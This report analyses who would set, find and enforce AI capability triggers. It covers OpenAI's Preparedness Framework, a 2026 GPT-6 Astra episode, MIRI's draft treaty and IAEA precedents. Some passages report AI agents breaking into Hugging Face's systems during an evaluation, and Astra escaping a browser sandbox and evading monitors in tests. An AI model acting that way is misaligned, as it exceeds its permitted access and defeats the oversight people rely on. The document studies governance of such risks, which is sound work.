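# Who would decide that an AI capability trigger has been reached: the answers in published proposals for international agreements

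## What a capability trigger is, and the five powers involved in applying one

Researchers, campaigners and officials have proposed international agreements under which governments would restrict or stop the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems once the systems become dangerous enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has written a draft treaty. Other proposals call for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a cap on the computing power used for training, or a single laboratory run jointly by many countries. Most of these plans need somebody to decide when AI has become that dangerous. No international agreement of this kind is in force, and the company that builds a model currently makes that decision itself.

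### Triggers, thresholds, standards and bans

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI capability that sets off a restriction or a halt once a system reaches it. Developers have already written such triggers for themselves, as in OpenAI's internal rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

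A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

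The wording of a trigger determines how early it can fire. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Nobody could establish that a model had done this until the acceleration had already lasted for months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might appear sooner but would be harder for evaluators to recognise.

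A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A rule might cover every training run above 10^26 FLOP, for example, whatever the model can do. Drafters often use compute as a stand-in for capability because officials can count it before a run begins. However, OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025 partly because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Its rules therefore extend to minor updates, and to small models distilled from larger ones, if their abilities jump unexpectedly. Such a model could cross a capability trigger while staying well under a compute threshold.

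Safety standards set conditions on how developers work. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Apart from the word "frontier", that condition doesn't refer to any level of ability.

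A trigger permits development up to a line and raises the question of what should happen there, whereas a general ban prohibits a class of system from the outset. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the United States Congress that would, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI far more capable than humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Even under a ban, somebody has to decide whether a given system belongs to the prohibited class.

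Actual proposals combine these devices. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlined principles for American legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for the law to tie the pace of development to the progress of safeguards. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describes a rule under which training or deployment could be blocked when a model's capabilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in protection. Somebody would therefore have to judge both the model's capabilities and the adequacy of its safeguards. OpenAI's Critical clause has the same structure.

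### The five powers

"Authority over the trigger" sounds like one thing that one body either has or lacks. In practice it consists of five powers.

Setting the trigger means writing down the level and revising it later. For example, a conference of governments might adopt a sentence that defines a dangerous degree of skill at cyberattack. Somebody then has to gather the evidence. Technical staff might enter a company's premises and run hacking tasks on an unreleased model. The finding is the official decision that a system has reached the trigger, such as a vote by a group of scientists that the test results meet the definition. A halt order is an instruction, given after a finding, to stop or pause training or deployment. A council of ministers might send one to a named company. Somebody may also be able to block or undo the order, as a government could by refusing its consent if the treaty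 required it.

Each of those examples puts a power in different hands, and drafters can do the same. Amodei's plan divides two of the powers. InfoCom reports that state agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, and Common Dreams reports that the government would have authority to block models deemed unsafe. A licensed private laboratory could thus gather the evidence on which a government department acts. Drafters can also combine powers. For example, if an agreement provides that a finding stops the work automatically, whoever makes the finding also orders the halt.

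OpenAI separates test scores from the finding that a model has reached a trigger. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", scores that the company fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a trigger. Passing one does not establish that the model has reached the trigger. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results, may ask for deeper research, and reaches a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The committee can therefore discount a test because it is misleading or because its result is inconvenient. An international body with the same discretion could do so too, whoever ran its tests.

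The powers also depend on one another. A panel with authority to make findings can do little if the company or its government withholds access to the model. A council authorized to order halts may never do so if the scientists below it must first agree unanimously on what the test results mean.

### Councils, inspectorates, vetoes and defaults

Proposals give these roles to a few kinds of institution. A council of states is a body of government representatives that decides by vote or consensus. An inspectorate is the permanent technical staff of an international body, who examine sites, records and models. An expert panel consists of scientists who are chosen for their expertise and do not vote on behalf of governments. Some countries have a safety institute, a national public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that tests advanced AI models.

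Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so any member can block it. A veto gives only certain members the power to block a decision, even one that all the others support. The default is what happens if the deciders cannot agree or do not act, and it matters as much as the voting rule.

In a hypothetical council of twenty states, a two-thirds majority takes fourteen votes, so any seven members can block a decision. Those seven can keep a dangerous run going if the treaty lets training continue until the council orders a halt, or keep training beyond a certain level prohibited if the treaty requires the council's permission for it. Under a consensus rule, a single member could do either.

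OpenAI has a small-scale internal default of pausing work when in doubt. Its monitoring system raises an urgent alert when a model seems to have violated a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

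### Who decides at present: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Without an international agreement, developers' own safety frameworks serve in place of a treaty, and in the summer of 2026 one of them was used at its highest level. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Another OpenAI model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the break-in, but its own test results soon raised concern.

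On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI meant to continue evaluating before making a final determination.

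On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It gave the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the test material in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective enclosure and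 gained full administrative control of a hardened operating system. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions initially open only to a small group of testers.

The company held all five powers throughout, although its framework divides them among offices within the company.

| Power | Who holds it under the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did with Astra |
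|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | OpenAI's staff; the Safety Advisory Group approves the underlying threat models | Applied its own definition of Critical |
| Gathering the evidence | OpenAI's evaluators, with outside testers where OpenAI sees a need | Ran its own benchmarks and expert-led attacks |
| Making the finding | Safety Advisory Group | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August; threshold met on 1 September |
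| Ordering the halt | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's recommendation | Paused some Astra work; held the largest run until 28 August |
| Blocking or undoing the order | Leadership may reject recommendations; a committee of the board oversees | Judged the safeguards sufficient on 1 September; released on 3 September |

OpenAI declared on the same day, and on the same page, that the trigger had been reached and that its own safeguards were sufficient for release. Its framework permits this because it requires a halt only until adequate safeguards exist, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The pauses all began before the finding, and the large run to train future versions of Astra had resumed four days before it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 rules, had complained that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.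 OpenAI had written in the framework itself that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra had possibly already reached it, OpenAI still described the update as something it would do.

A more favourable reading is that OpenAI acted on suspicion, twenty-five days before it was prepared to make a finding, and accepted delays that no outside body had ordered. A treaty that required the deciders to be certain would not have restricted Astra until September. The date of a halt can therefore shift by weeks depending on whether a trigger requires proof that a model has reached the level or only a failure to show that it has not, and weeks matter at the present pace of development.

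The episode cannot show how the arrangement would hold up if the company's judgement were worse or its competitors closer. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions.

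Since October, outsiders have gained some part in gathering the evidence. In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements under which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects this with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies, under which OpenAI had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces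 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The power to find that a trigger has been reached and the power to order a halt have not changed hands. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to release, and mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back. OpenAI writes that its judgements on whether the protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework made that group responsible for assessing the safeguards, so the newer wording looks looser, though it may only be a summary.

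On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI too called for more than company rules. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes standards common to all leading developers, who would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before progressing past "successive capability thresholds". Altman and Brockman complain of having to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They favour measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. This bears directly on Astra, which OpenAI had found harder to monitor than its predecessor and able to evade the company's monitors in some adversarial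 tests. The post does not set a level for the first threshold, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not say who would check that laboratories comply or what would happen to one that did not.

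## Two governments above a technical body: the MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would take the five powers away from companies and divide them between two governments and a technical body under them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop progress toward ASI, possibly for decades. It contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each, so a reader can trace most of the powers to a particular clause.

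The draft exists in several versions. An earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Its council has fifteen member states, while the November version's has two. MIRI's *Summary*, a later, shorter account of the articles, keeps the two-member council and its voting rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. In the abstract, they still concede that the political will for it does not exist.

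### Numbers in place of a finding

Article II defines ASI as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that directly, and the draft does not require such a test. Under the same article, any AI development that breaks the limits on training and lacks explicit authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft therefore relies on a measurement of computing power and this presumption instead of a finding about what the system can do.

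Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need approval and supervision, and smaller runs need neither. The draft uses compute as a proxy for capability because Scher and colleagues think nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

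The ban would halt frontier development as soon as the two governments brought the agreement into force, without any later decision that a model had become dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the Strict Threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

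Article IV contains a capability trigger for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft allows. The technical body may order a pause if "monitoring indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. Officials might also need to change the three limits as methods improve, and inspectors would have to decide which runs may begin.

### Consensus, vetoes and thirty days

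Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council is made up of states, initially the United States and China. The Technical Body is an inspectorate whose divisions track chips, control research and review models, among other tasks. The Council appoints the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

Council members hold two blocking powers. The Council needs consensus for every "proactive" decision, and any member acting alone can veto a decision of the technical body. China, for example, could prevent the Council from adopting an American proposal, and it could also cancel a decision the Director-General had already made.

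The draft does not define "proactive", but the word presumably covers appointing and recalling the Director-General. If so, neither government could dismiss a Director-General on its own. Either could, however, refuse to agree on a successor when the term ended, and Article III does not provide for an acting head. Without a Director-General, the technical body would also lack the only official who can make emergency changes.

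Those emergency changes are the technical body's main power to act before the governments agree. The Director-General may immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if tests showed models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP to be unexpectedly dangerous, the Director-General could immediately lower the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^23. It would return to 10^24 after thirty days unless both governments had accepted the lower number.

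The draft is unclear on whether a government can cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are over. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the technical body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto by any Council member, which suggests that a government can, but Article III provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests otherwise. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a change after it lapses. If reissuing is allowed, the Director-General could keep a lower threshold in force indefinitely. Otherwise, the emergency power can lower the threshold for only thirty days.

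When the governments disagree about a permanent change to a limit, the existing limit stays. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also lets either government block tighter ones. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued through a two-year deadlock, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. The draft's ban on research into better training methods should slow this, though the drafters expect some progress anyway.

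Other member states have little say over these numbers. The Council may invite selected governments to its debates, but those governments cannot vote. Under Article XIV, amendments to the main text take effect when the Council reaches consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt", and may attend a review conference every three years. The commentary on that article mentions "substantial support from the parties", although the article requires the support of only two of them.

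### Starting a run and pausing one

Before a developer trains a model in the monitored band, its government must report the run to the technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body may refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must then approve the run in writing, and "either may withhold approval or require modifications".

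Once training begins, the technical body may monitor it and request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If the body sees something worrisome, it can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it judges that training can safely continue. Article IV does not exempt such an order from the general veto in Article III, so either government could cancel the pause.

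Either government can therefore block a run before it starts or veto the technical body's attempt to pause it later. This makes a dangerous run much easier to stop before it starts than afterwards, even if both governments usually judge well. Suppose that a run is dangerous and that each government independently backs the correct finding with probability 0.8. The run starts only if both governments miss the danger, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they block it 96% of the time. Once the run has started, a pause survives only if neither government vetoes it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

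| Probability that each government backs a correct finding | Chance of refusing a dangerous run at the start | Chance that a correct pause survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 99.75% | 90.25% |

The figures for the pause are optimistic because they assume the technical body has already noticed the danger and issued the order. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of a lasting pause falls from 64% to about 51%.

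The draft allows the Council to expand and gives "each member" a veto, so adding governments would make a pause even less likely to survive. If five members each independently backed a correct finding with probability 0.8, a pause would survive about 33% of the time. Expansion would not change the check at the start, because Article IV assigns that approval to inspectors representing the United States and China by name.

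The same rules have the opposite effect on harmless runs. If each government independently and wrongly objects to a safe run 10% of the time, the two will block 19% of safe runs at the start. A mistaken pause would last only if both governments made the same mistake, which would happen 1% of the time. This combination may suit a treaty meant to prevent training, but requiring both governments to agree on a lasting pause also makes it harder to stop a run that turns out to be dangerous halfway through.

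#### Why the governments would not judge independently

In the calculation, the two governments judge the same evidence separately, but one of them will usually host the run. The company may be a national champion, the model may have military uses, and a long pause could give the other country an advantage. The host therefore has reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence to doubt a warning, while its rival has reasons to believe it too easily.

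Suppose the host government backs a correct finding with probability 0.4 and the rival with probability 0.95, and that they decide independently. They would refuse a dangerous run 97% of the time, because the rival's inspector can refuse it alone. A pause would survive only 38% of the time, because it needs both governments' support. Even if their decisions are related, the chance of refusing the run is at least 95%, the probability for the more worried government, and the chance of a pause surviving is at most 40%, the probability for the less willing one.

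The governments' judgements could also be correlated. Both would receive the same data from the technical body, so a misleading test might fool both. They might also trade approvals, with the United States accepting a Chinese run in return for China accepting an American one. If their judgements always coincided, and each was right 80% of the time, both checks would work 80% of the time and the asymmetry would disappear. The check at the start would then be less reliable than if the governments judged independently, and the check for a pause would be more reliable.

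If a government vetoed a pause, its rival's inspector could refuse to approve any later run in that country, without giving a reason. This threat might make vetoes rare, but it would be weaker when the current run is worth more to the government than all the runs that might follow, which is also when a pause would matter most.

#### The evidence arrives after the stronger check

Before training, the inspectors can examine the code, the data and the planned amount of computation, but not the model's abilities, because the model does not exist yet. Evidence of a dangerous ability would come from the checkpoints, after both inspectors have signed. The draft therefore gives the governments their firmest control before training, when they know least about the model. The technical body knows most once there are checkpoints to examine, but the draft gives it only a reversible power at that stage.

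Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the training cap for safety. They set it at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained below that size with mid-2025 methods not to be dangerous. The pause is a backup in case they are wrong or methods improve. It matters more for the exceptions that Article IV allows. The technical body may authorize some activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these can include training runs above the Strict Threshold. Either government may veto an exception. Once such a run is under way, the host could also veto an order to pause it.

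Article IV leaves open whether an inspector may withdraw an approval after training has begun. It requires written approval "before training may commence", and the natural reading is that the inspectors' power ends there. If inspectors could withdraw approval later, either government could stop a run at any time and the asymmetry would disappear.

The draft also sets no deadline for vetoes. If neither government objects to a pause at first, the technical body will eventually have to decide whether training can resume, and either government could veto that decision too. One government could then veto resumption while the other tried to veto the original pause order, weeks after it took effect. The draft has no rule for which veto would prevail.

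Article IV's power to pause also covers only training. Scher and colleagues' framework concentrates on training because they argue that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since officials would afterwards also have to control the running of the model, by more invasive means. A finished model that turned out to be dangerous would fall under Article I's general prohibition on deploying ASI, but the draft gives the technical body no equivalent power to pause it.

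### Who sees the test results

Most of the draft's inspection system concerns chips. Parties must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold, so a small unmonitored cluster would be impractical for a banned run. According to MIRI, a facility must shut down if the technical body cannot verify what its chips are doing, whereas uncertainty in a dispute over a pause lets training continue.

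Under Article XIII, the technical body may require evaluations of any model that developers trained within the limits. Its own officials run the evaluations, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and it chooses the methods. The results inform decisions about whether to change the limits on training, chip clusters and research. A bad result becomes evidence for a lower threshold, which takes effect only if the two governments accept it. The result does not by itself restrict the tested model.

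The technical body "may provide a summary" of the results to member states, but Article X requires it to give the United States and China, unfiltered, all the information it receives or generates that bears on compliance. Each of the two countries also uses its intelligence services to run its own verification effort. Scher and colleagues consider this essential, since neither country would trust a verdict that it could not check. The arrangement also means that the technical body cannot prevent the host government from learning early that a test has gone badly, which would give that government time to prepare a veto.

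The Director-General's one counterweight is Article XIII, which permits the technical body to publish detailed information if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A government could try to veto publication beforehand, but a veto afterwards would achieve nothing. The Director-General could therefore make cancelling a pause embarrassing for a government by showing the public the evidence for the pause.

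### Searching a suspected site

Routine reporting and inspections would not cover a secret data centre, so Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to the site of a suspected violation. Any party may request one, and the Council may also propose one after analysing intelligence or a whistleblower's report. Once the Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

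The Council must approve an inspection by consensus, and the draft does not bar a government from voting on an inspection of its own territory. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites or an ally's. A smaller state would have no such protection if the two governments agreed to inspect it. The inspected party must approve the inspectors, so it has some influence over the visit even after the Council agrees.

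Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote its rule that every member may request an inspection of any place under another member's control. The Convention's voting rule is the reverse of the draft's. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, so 31 governments would have to vote against it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote.

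Under the Convention, 31 other governments must vote to stop a challenge inspection, but under the MIRI draft the United States or China can block an inspection of itself by refusing consent. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical part of the agreement because, without a credible threat of detection, the parties may fear that their rivals are cheating. That threat is hardly credible against a government that can veto its own inspection. The commentary does not mention the Convention's three-quarters rule or explain why the draft departs from it.

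Perhaps the drafters assumed that neither power would accept a foreign inspection it could not refuse. The permanent inspectors and national intelligence services would also catch some of what a challenge inspection is meant to find. Both would be least useful for finding a small undeclared facility. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but consider it unclear whether anyone could find one with 1,000.

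### When a government acts alone

When one party accuses another of a violation, Article XI requires the accused party to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. Unresolved complaints go to the Council. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The article does not bar an accused Council member from the decision, so under the consensus rule the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

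Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement may take Protective Actions without the Council's permission. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China carried it out, that government could presumably block a finding that it was disproportionate.

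In effect, this lets any member state make a finding and enforce a halt by itself, if it has the means. This might discourage the two governments from misusing their vetoes. If Washington refused an inspection that Beijing had good reason to request, Beijing could treat the refusal as further evidence and begin to escalate. Scher and colleagues point out that states already act this way when they feel threatened, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that an explicit rule deters violations better and limits abuse.

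The route is poorly suited to a vetoed pause. A run that both inspectors approved and that stayed within the FLOP limits would not violate Article IV, nor would it trigger the presumption of an intent to build ASI, which covers only unauthorized development beyond the limits. A government alarmed by the run would have to argue that continuing it broke Article I's general commitment not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The legal grounds for intervention are thus clearest for secret or oversized runs, and a run that became dangerous under supervision would be the hardest to act against.

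### From fifteen votes to two vetoes

The earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website instead creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all member states and an Executive Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have seats, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. No member has a veto. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General needs two-thirds.

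| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a FLOP threshold permanently | Majority of the Council members voting | Either government can block it |
| Allowing a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Agency reviews the report; 30 days without a response counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Pausing a run | Agency orders it; no single state has a veto | Technical body orders it; either government can veto |
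| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of fifteen | Consensus of two |
| Amending the main text | No member state may reject the amendment | Consensus of two |

The November version made the check at the start of a run stricter. In the earlier draft, a run could begin if the agency did not answer the report within 30 days, so an overworked agency might have let one through by default. The agency could, however, extend its review without limit, and parties could appeal against long delays. Under the November rules, a run cannot begin if either inspector fails to respond.

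The pause is weaker in the later draft. The earlier draft does not specify how its Council would reverse a pause, but the Council ordinarily decides by majority, so eight of its fifteen members would have to oppose the pause. If each member independently backed a correct finding with probability 0.8, the pause would survive 99.6% of the time, against 64% with two vetoes. The real figure for the Council would be lower because governments vote in blocs, but the host would still have to persuade seven other members before it could restart the run.

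Smaller majorities could decide other questions. The earlier draft sets the quorum at two-thirds, or ten members, and six of those ten could keep or abandon an emergency change to a threshold. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours before voting. Unlike in the November draft, a deadlock between Washington and Beijing would not settle the matter, because the thirteen other members could outvote either of them.

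The November draft also gives the governments more control over the evidence. In the earlier draft, the agency's staff interview researchers, monitor data centres and carry out inspections. The agency shares information about declared runs only if it finds a violation, and it must then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. In the November draft, the parties monitor the data centres, the technical body coordinates the monitoring, and American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Other parties lose the right to see the evidence of a violation in a declared run.

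### Why only two governments

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the small Council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement could work without both. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each country also wants to verify the other's compliance itself, and parallel verification lets both do so while giving up as little autonomy as possible. With fewer governments needed to approve changes, the agreement can also adapt more easily in a fast-moving field. The drafters leave the final membership to negotiation and expect that other powerful states may demand seats.

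The earlier draft proposed a powerful agency, but its notes list two drawbacks. Such an agency requires more trust between the parties, and some governments might doubt that it could resist its strongest members. According to the same notes, technical experts may not trust governments to settle difficult technical questions or to adapt quickly enough when the technology changes. The November draft gives governments the final say by letting the experts act first, subject to a veto.

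Flexibility is a better argument for a small Council than for the vetoes. Two governments can agree faster than fifteen, but under a consensus rule a two-member Council cannot act when they disagree. A pause could stay fast without giving up political control if the order stood for thirty days whatever the governments thought, as emergency changes to the thresholds seem to. The draft does not explain why a change to a threshold should have that protection when an order to stop a particular run does not.

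One published objection to the proposal is that no superpower would give up so much power to an international body. The vetoes partly answer this, since Washington and Beijing could each overrule the technical body. Other countries would give up more power and have less control over decisions. According to MIRI's announcement of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members could use AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would face export controls and perhaps sanctions and visa bans. In a follow-up post, MIRI (2025) compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance. The incentives give smaller countries reasons to join but no influence over where the limits lie.

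A related worry is that the agreement would enable authoritarian rule, because it centralizes chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, since without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first ASI. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. The move from fifteen governments to two reduced multilateral control, so the draft now depends more on the other two.

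Other critics prefer slow, supervised development to a halt. They doubt that a halt could last for decades, because governments change and such agreements often collapse in war games. They also argue that banning so much research would slow safety research, which requires studying capable models. The drafters reply that nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve, so the agreement must be able to last for decades, even if leaders later find that a shorter halt is enough.

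In the paper's main text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (the problems of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that the methods work for ASI, and strong controls against misuse. The articles do not name a panel to judge whether these conditions have been met. Under Article XIV the Council would decide, so the halt would continue if one government thought alignment was solved and the other did not. The dissatisfied government could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain exposed to Protective Actions after it left.

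## Inspectors who report to a board of states: agencies modelled on the IAEA

Under the MIRI draft, either of two governments can overrule the inspectors. The IAEA, which several AI proposals name as their model, puts its inspectors under a board of 35 governments, none of which has a veto. Since 1991 that board has found six countries in breach of their nuclear agreements. These cases are the best available evidence of how such a body turns inspectors' reports into an official decision and how long that takes.

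### From the inspector to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Each of these states must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material, and let inspectors check that none of it goes to weapons. A government that wants to build a reactor must give the agency the design beforehand, but it does not need the agency's permission. The IAEA's Statute provides for approval of designs in projects that the agency assists or that the parties ask it to safeguard. In those cases, the agency may consider only whether the plant would serve a military purpose, meet safety standards and allow effective inspection.

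Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" for each step.

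The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. A finding needs a majority of those "present and voting", and two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must attend. Abstentions therefore do not count against a finding, so in principle two governments could outvote one while 21 others abstained. The voting rule does not exclude an accused state on the Board, but that state would have only one of the 35 votes.

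After a finding, the agency can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, or suspend the state's privileges as a member, but it cannot order a government to close a plant. Only the Security Council can impose binding measures, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Governments thus set the trigger when they negotiate the agreements, inspectors gather the evidence, the Board makes the finding, and the Security Council orders any halt.

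The Board has much more discretion than the word "shall" suggests. Carlson (2022) writes in *IAEA safeguards* that states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. He takes it to mean a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the treaty, since nothing less would deserve the Security Council's attention. In 2003 the secretariat decided it was no longer bound to use the term "non-compliance" in each case, according to Findlay (2015) in *Proliferation Alert!*. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, approves of the decision because he thinks the staff protect their reputation for neutrality by describing what they have found and leaving the verdict to governments.

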